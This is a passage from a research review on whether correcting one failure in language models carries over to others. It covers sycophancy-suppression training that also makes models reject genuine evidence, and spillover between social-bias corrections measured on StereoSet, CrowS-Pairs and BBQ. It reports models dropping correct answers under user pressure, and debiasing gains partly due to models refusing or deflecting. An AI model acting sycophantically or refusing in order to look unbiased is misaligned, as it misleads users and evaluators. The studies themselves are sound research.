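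Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured both sides of this trade-off by counting how often a model dropped a correct answer when a user suggested a wrong one, and how often it corrected a wrong answer when given a note with supporting evidence. They then trained four open models to prefer keeping correct answers under pressure. The table shows the percentage-point changes for Llama-3.1-8B on two datasets. In joint training, the model also learned to accept evidence.

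| Dataset | Training | Gives in to pressure | Accepts a reference note | Accepts the same note as the user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking | Against pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Fact checking | Joint | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| Little-known facts | Against pressure | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| Little-known facts | Joint | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |

Training against pressure made the model give in less often in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. In nine of those 12, the model also became less willing to accept evidence in at least one of the two forms, though in one case by only 1.2 points. The four combinations where training did not reduce giving in all involved Qwen3-8B, which rarely gave in before training and did so more often afterwards. Joint training helped but did not remove the problem in every model.

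Instructions can cause over-correction too. In *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), telling two Claude models not to be sycophantic made them more likely to disagree with a user.

Part of the trade-off may come from tests that cut the model's reply short. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged Qwen3-4B with a message that gave no reason, only doubt and "Are you sure?". With at most 96 tokens (word fragments) for its reply, the model corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points. With 1,024 tokens the rates were 43.2% and 13.6%, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points. If a is the accuracy before the challenge, c the correction rate and k the rate of abandoning right answers, then

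change in accuracy = (1 − a) · c − a · k

When a is 66%, the longer replies gain 0.34 × 43.2 = 14.7 points and lose 0.66 × 13.6 = 9.0, a net gain of 5.7 points. A model that ignored such challenges would not get this gain, even though the challenges contain no evidence.

Lee also tried adding a direction to the model's activations to stop it from abandoning right answers, and read the final answer without letting the model reason. The rate of abandoning right answers fell from 6.1% to zero, but the rate of correcting wrong ones fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. Scaling down attention to cues similarly removed the benefit of correct cues along with the harm from wrong ones.

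Developers may avoid this conflict by specifying when the model should change its answer. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin (2026) gave separate rewards for resisting pressure and for using evidence, and used training examples that paired the same kinds of pressure with opposing evidence. The training also reduced sycophancy by up to 17 points under a form of pressure it had not included.

### Shifts compared with responses

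Anchor regression predicts overlap only from how biases move a model's features. Its prediction agrees with the response account for users' suggestions and mislabelled examples, because the model should answer as if the suggestion or examples were absent. The two accounts can disagree about unsupported pressure and genuine evidence, which may move the features in similar ways but call for opposite responses.

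Ma and colleagues separately averaged the changes in activations caused by messages that applied pressure and messages that gave evidence, and found cosines between the two averages of 0.40 to 0.84. If the linear theory applies, training against pressure should remove 16% to 71% of the squared effect of evidence. On the response account, the model would neglect evidence if it learned to keep its answer, but would still use evidence if it learned to change its answer only for a reason.

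Llama's fact-checking results fit the overlap prediction, but its results on little-known facts do not, because evidence gained influence there. Training also raised the model's accuracy on the little-known facts by 7.8 points before any pressure or evidence, so the set of wrong answers left to correct had changed. The cosines are also doubtful, because both averages compare a conversation that has a second message with one that doesn't, and some of the overlap may come from the extra message itself. Lee found a cosine of 0.785 between two directions in a similar measurement, but abandoned it because randomly shuffled labels gave values of 0.6 to 0.9.

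The response account also has a weakness, because researchers usually infer the learned response from the results it is meant to explain. Gautam and colleagues described the calm model as cooperative after seeing it adopt the outlook of violent people. A fairer test would train two copies of a model on the same user messages, one to keep its answer and the other to re-examine it. Researchers would predict in advance how each copy would treat new arguments and evidence. The messages move the original model's features identically in both cases, so an account based only on those movements predicts the same transfer for both copies.

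## Transfer between social biases

Training a model to answer "not enough information" whenever a question gives no evidence could affect its answers about any social group, whereas training it only to associate women with engineering would not obviously change how it treats Muslims or older people. Researchers have tried both approaches, and the effects on untargeted attributes range from broad improvement to frequent harm.

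Spillover involves two different biases, whereas two similar-sounding questions each follow the same bias through different stages of a model's development. The first is whether biases in a pretrained model survive when developers adapt it to a task. The bias transfer hypothesis is that they do, and *Bias after Prompting* supports it for prompting, with correlations of at least 0.94 between a model's gender biases across 40 occupations before and after adaptation. The second is whether debiasing a model before fine-tuning, known as upstream mitigation, makes the fine-tuned model fairer. Jin and colleagues found that it can.

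### How the main tests score bias

StereoSet contains items with whole sentences as well as items with a gap to fill. After the context "My neighbor is Hispanic", the model compares a stereotype ("He doesn't speak English"), an anti-stereotype ("He went to college and is a teacher") and an unrelated sentence ("Dogs have funny tails"). The stereotype score, ideally 50, is the percentage of items on which the model prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype. The language modelling score, ideally 100, measures how often it prefers a related sentence to the unrelated one. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, use StereoSet's formula for combining the two:

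combined score = language modelling score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) ÷ 50

CrowS-Pairs consists of 1,508 pairs of nearly identical sentences, one stereotyped and one anti-stereotyped, covering nine attributes. Its score is the percentage of pairs in which the model rates the stereotyped sentence as more likely. It has no unrelated sentences, so it can't detect a loss of coherence.

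BBQ has 58,492 multiple-choice questions. In one, parents are choosing between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the question is who is a good preschool teacher. The correct answer is "Not answerable". Another version adds that the man had more experience and the woman had many bad reviews, which makes "The male teacher" correct. Half of BBQ's questions are ambiguous, like the first version, and half provide the missing evidence. A model that always answered "Not answerable" would get only the ambiguous half right.

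The combined score can reveal when a model's stereotype score is near 50 only because the model has become incoherent. In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 Large to forget stereotypes while retaining anti-stereotypes. The resulting model had a stereotype score of 53.7, a language modelling score of 93.0 and a combined score of 86.0. Without the part of the objective that retains anti-stereotypes, the stereotype score was closer to 50, at 47.6, but the language modelling score fell to 57.7 and the combined score to 54.9.

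### Improvements on untargeted attributes

*Towards Transfer Unlearning* (2024) reported an early positive result in GPT-2, a model far smaller than today's chat models. Lu, Isonuma and colleagues collected hate speech against women, had GPT-4 pick out the harmful words, and trained GPT-2 for 50 steps to give those words a lower probability in context. The table shows how often the model preferred the stereotype.

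| Attribute | CrowS-Pairs before | CrowS-Pairs after | StereoSet before | StereoSet after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (trained) | 58.4% | 56.1% | 63.1% | 61.2% |
| Race | 57.8% | 55.0% | 60.0% | 57.4% |
| Religion | 67.6% | 63.8% | 57.0% | 53.2% |

The language modelling score fell only from 91.2 to 89.9, so incoherence probably explains little of the improvement. But the changes in bias are small. The improvement on religion amounts to four of 105 sentence pairs in CrowS-Pairs and three of 79 items in StereoSet.

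Race and religion bias fell by at least as much as gender bias, which suggests that the training changed something not specific to women. Lu and colleagues propose that the model represents words such as "women" and "Black" close together because they appear in similar contexts. More simply, hate speech may use many of the same insults for different groups. One training sentence was "Women have no backbones", and a model that learns to avoid such an insult after "women" may also avoid it after the names of other groups. In that case, the training data partly covered the other biases. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and it has no control in which the model unlearned neutral text.

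*A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) also reports improvements beyond the trained attributes. Debiasing small models on gender and race shifted their CrowS-Pairs scores for socioeconomic status, nationality, religion and physical appearance. TinyBERT's overall score fell from 58.2 to 46.2, overshooting the ideal of 50.

*Debias It Yourself* (September 2026) is a more direct attempt to teach a general skill. It turns five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people into three-step procedures for a model. In one, the model recognises a stereotype, explains why it may be wrong and replaces it with a fairer statement. In another, it imagines a person who contradicts the stereotype. In the other three, it looks for information about the individual, takes that person's perspective or recalls a positive encounter. None of the steps is specific to gender,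 so a model that learned them on gender could in principle use them for age or religion.

In the transfer test, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on gender examples and tested it on other attributes. All five procedures reduced bias on those attributes. Recalling a positive encounter transferred best and replacing stereotypes transferred least. The paper reports the largest reduction as 14.8% in one place and 14.8 percentage points in another. If a model's score is 15 points from the ideal, the first reduction leaves it 12.8 points away and the second leaves it 0.2 points away. The description of the results chart supports the smaller effect.

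The method's strongest overall results need an explanation other than transfer from gender. Fine-tuning Llama on examples covering the full range of attributes moved its CrowS-Pairs score only 0.7 points closer to the ideal, which could be due to chance. Asking the trained model to revise its first answer brought the improvement to 15.0 points. The revision prompt is an instruction to remove any bias present, so it covers every attribute directly.

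Some of the improvement may also come from models refusing to answer, which avoids stereotypes without giving fairer answers. In a small test of open-ended writing, training and revision together reduced a harm score from 0.96 to at most 0.10 on a six-point scale, but the score for refusing or deflecting rose from 0.10 to at least 1.90 out of 2.

*BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training models on StereoSet and tested the results on nine attributes in BBQ. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce anti-stereotyped responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to make the anti-stereotyped response more likely relative to the stereotyped one. DPO on gender examples alone worked about as well as DPO on all types of bias, while supervised fine-tuning generalised best when the examples covered all types.

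DPO's effects were modest and depended on the model. With all types of bias in the training data, the share of answers that Xu and colleagues counted as bias-free rose from 52.4% to 58.6% in a Llama model but fell from 44.3% to 43.4% in a Qwen model. The gender examples may also have covered other attributes. In one, the preferred description of a physicist is "She is a young woman with perfect vision" and the rejected one is "He is an older white male with glasses." These descriptions also differ in age and eyesight, and only the second mentions race. Xu and colleagues similarly suggest that the gender data may implicitly cover other biases, such as socioeconomic bias, but they did not test this.

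Tests that cover more types of bias would make it easier to choose held-out biases that the training examples do not mention. *Open-DeBias* (2025) provides a question-answering benchmark with 31 categories of bias, along with a debiasing method that trains small modules added to a model.

### Harmful spillover

Chand and colleagues tested four debiasing methods on ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Each run targeted one attribute (gender, profession, race or religion), and the researchers then measured all four. This gave 160 runs and 480 measurements of spillover onto untargeted attributes. The combined score became significantly worse in 31.5% of the spillover measurements, and it improved significantly on the targeted attribute in only 20.6% of runs.

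The combined score also falls when a model becomes less coherent, so the 31.5% is not the share of untargeted biases that grew. Language modelling scores fell on average in seven of the ten models. The average results look more like general damage than a trade between biases. When the methods targeted race, the combined score fell by 1.7 points on race and 3.2 on profession. When they targeted profession, it fell by 3.2 points on profession itself. However, some individual runs did reduce the targeted stereotype while increasing others.

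The interventions often failed to reduce the bias they targeted. Two of them remove a direction from the model's activations, as Fein and colleagues did for reward models. The direction for gender, for example, comes from the differences between phrases such as "He is" and "She is". Removing such a direction at one layer lowered the target's stereotype score in 35% of runs, and removing it at five layers did so in 42.5%. Prompting succeeded in 45% of runs, and BiasEdit, which trains small networks to edit the model's weights, succeeded in 72.5%. If an intervention does not reduce its target, its effects on other attributes are little evidence of whether a successful correction transfers.

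Religion had both the most harmful and the most beneficial spillovers. Chand and colleagues suggest that models represent religion in ways that overlap heavily with other attributes. They also point out that the test had few religion items. With only 78, one changed answer moves the stereotype score by 1.3 points, compared with 0.1 points for the 976 race items. Some apparent benefits were also misleading. The three largest beneficial spillovers all came from BiasEdit, and in one of them the language modelling score fell by more than 20%.

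In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) found that a method that worked on its target bias had both beneficial and harmful side effects. They used DPO to train Mistral, Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 3,847 gender questions from BBQ. Training favoured the correct answer over each wrong one, so the models learned to choose "Not answerable" when evidence was missing and to name a person when it was present. They then tested the models on nine other attributes, counting transgender identity separately from gender.

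Overall accuracy rose for every attribute in every model. On ambiguous questions, accuracy rose significantly in 14 of the 27 combinations of model and untargeted attribute, fell significantly in five, and showed no clear change in eight. Physical appearance was the most affected attribute, with accuracy falling in all three models. The table shows accuracy before and after training for the five significant falls.

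| Model and attribute | Ambiguous questions | Questions with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, physical appearance | 57.6% → 43.3% | 68.0% → 88.2% |
| Mistral, physical appearance | 88.8% → 77.8% | 47.3% → 72.5% |
| Qwen, physical appearance | 88.1% → 85.7% | 66.9% → 75.6% |
| Llama, sexual orientation | 73.4% → 67.8% | 86.1% → 98.6% |
| Llama, disability | 50.8% → 46.8% | 88.3% → 97.4% |

In all five cases, accuracy rose on questions with evidence. The models may have become more willing to name a person whether or not the evidence justified it. That would be a serious error on ambiguous questions but would not necessarily mean that they stereotyped more, because accuracy doesn't show whether the wrong answers followed the stereotype.

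Mistral's fall in accuracy on physical appearance is also partly an artefact of how invalid answers were handled. Before training, Mistral gave 31 answers in this category in an invalid format, and the accuracy figures exclude them. Counting invalid answers as wrong reduces the fall from 11.0 points to 7.6. Training also taught Mistral the answer format, and no control model was trained on unrelated multiple-choice questions, so some of the improvements may have nothing to do with bias.

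### Changing associations or teaching a procedure

The type of correction could explain part of the disagreement. Removing a gender direction or editing the weights behind particular stereotypes changes how a model represents certain groups. There is no general reason to expect this to shrink other biases, and as with reward models, it can enlarge a bias that overlaps with the target. Teaching a model a rule such as "don't infer a person's abilities from their group" might reduce other biases too, because the rule applies equally to every group.

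The results of Paraschou and colleagues partly support this explanation. Their models learned a rule from gender questions, which was to name a person when the evidence was clear and otherwise decline to answer. Overall accuracy improved on all nine other attributes. Naming a person correctly carried over to every attribute, but declining to answer did not carry over to physical appearance. Training had rewarded both responses, and the models sometimes used the wrong one on new groups.

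Other results do not fit the division between associations and procedures. Lu and colleagues changed associations between particular words, yet race and religion bias also fell. One of the four methods Chand and colleagues tested was an instruction to avoid stereotypes about the targeted attribute, and it usually failed. That may be a poor test of instructions, however, because seven of the ten models, unlike those in *Debias It Yourself*, had not been trained to follow them.

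Xu and colleagues found that prompting reduced bias more than training did in models that can follow instructions. When they asked the Llama model to reason step by step to avoid bias, the share of its outputs that were bias-free rose from 52.4% to 82.8%, compared with 58.6% after DPO training. But the prompt asked the model to avoid bias in general, so it covered every tested attribute. The result therefore shows that a procedure for avoiding bias can work across attributes, but not that a model can learn such a procedure from gender and apply it to other attributes.

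DPO may also have taught a different procedure from the one BBQ requires. The preferred response in its training examples was always the anti-stereotyped one, so a model could have learned to choose whichever person does not fit the stereotype. This procedure transfers to new groups, but on an ambiguous question it replaces one unsupported guess with another. Xu and colleagues count both "unknown" and anti-stereotyped answers as bias-free, so their score cannot distinguish the two procedures.

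The studies suggest, but don't establish, that general procedures transfer better than changes to particular associations. None of them made a fair comparison, which would train copies of one model on the same gender examples, teaching one copy new associations and another to recognize when the evidence supports an answer.

### Correlated attributes and overlapping representations

Attributes that occur together in the world also occur together in text. Liu and colleagues, who developed the unlearning method, note that race and religion overlap heavily in some regions and that a model may use the same features for both. Correcting one could then change the other. Benchmarks also divide the attributes differently. StereoSet groups its race items by nationality, while CrowS-Pairs groups them by skin colour and has a separate category for nationality. A model debiased on StereoSet's race items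 would therefore have been trained on some of the stereotypes that CrowS-Pairs tests under nationality.

Correlation between attributes is a plausible cause of positive spillover, but none of these studies varied that correlation. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* reports improvements on untargeted attributes and infers that biases are probably correlated inside models. These improvements are weak evidence because a general effect of training could also have produced them. Researchers could test the explanation by varying how strongly gender and religion are linked in the training examples, then checking whether stronger links produce more spillover.

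A correction that reduces bias for every attribute may still leave some much more biased than others. *Beyond Model Weights* (2026) examined diffusion language models, which generate text by refining many words at once instead of writing from left to right. Adding a fairness penalty lowered bias fairly evenly across 11 categories. But in most versions, the categories with the most bias before training, including age and physical appearance, still had the most afterwards. The penalty used lists of groups from each category, so these results are not evidence of transfer.

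Overlapping internal representations are another suggested cause of transfer. Lu and colleagues use overlap to explain why several biases shrank together, while Chand and colleagues use it to explain why correcting one bias made others worse. As with prompt cues, researchers can't predict which result will occur unless they also know how the correction changes the shared part.

Neither paper measured the overlap. Chand and colleagues had computed a direction for each of the four attributes to remove it, so they could have compared the angles between these directions with the spillovers. If overlap causes the harm, removing a direction should have larger effects on attributes whose directions are closer to it. A rise in another stereotype might instead be a Whac-A-Mole effect, which requires no overlap.

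### Different scores for the same change

Existing results directly support only one explanation, which is that the metrics differ. Paraschou and colleagues found no harmful spillover when they combined ambiguous questions with questions that give evidence, but they found five harmful cases in the same models when they separated the two kinds.

Even on the same ambiguous questions, different scores can give opposite conclusions. Suppose a model answers 100 of them before and after debiasing:

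| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" (correct) | 60 | 50 |
| Stereotyped answers | 30 | 25 |
| Anti-stereotyped answers | 10 | 25 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Bias-free share | 70% | 75% |
| Stereotyped minus anti-stereotyped | 20 points | 0 points |

Paraschou and colleagues measure accuracy, so they would record a 10-point loss. Xu and colleagues measure the bias-free share, so they would record a 5-point gain. *Debias It Yourself* uses BBQ's own bias score. For ambiguous questions, that score is the difference in the last row, so the paper would record that the bias had disappeared.
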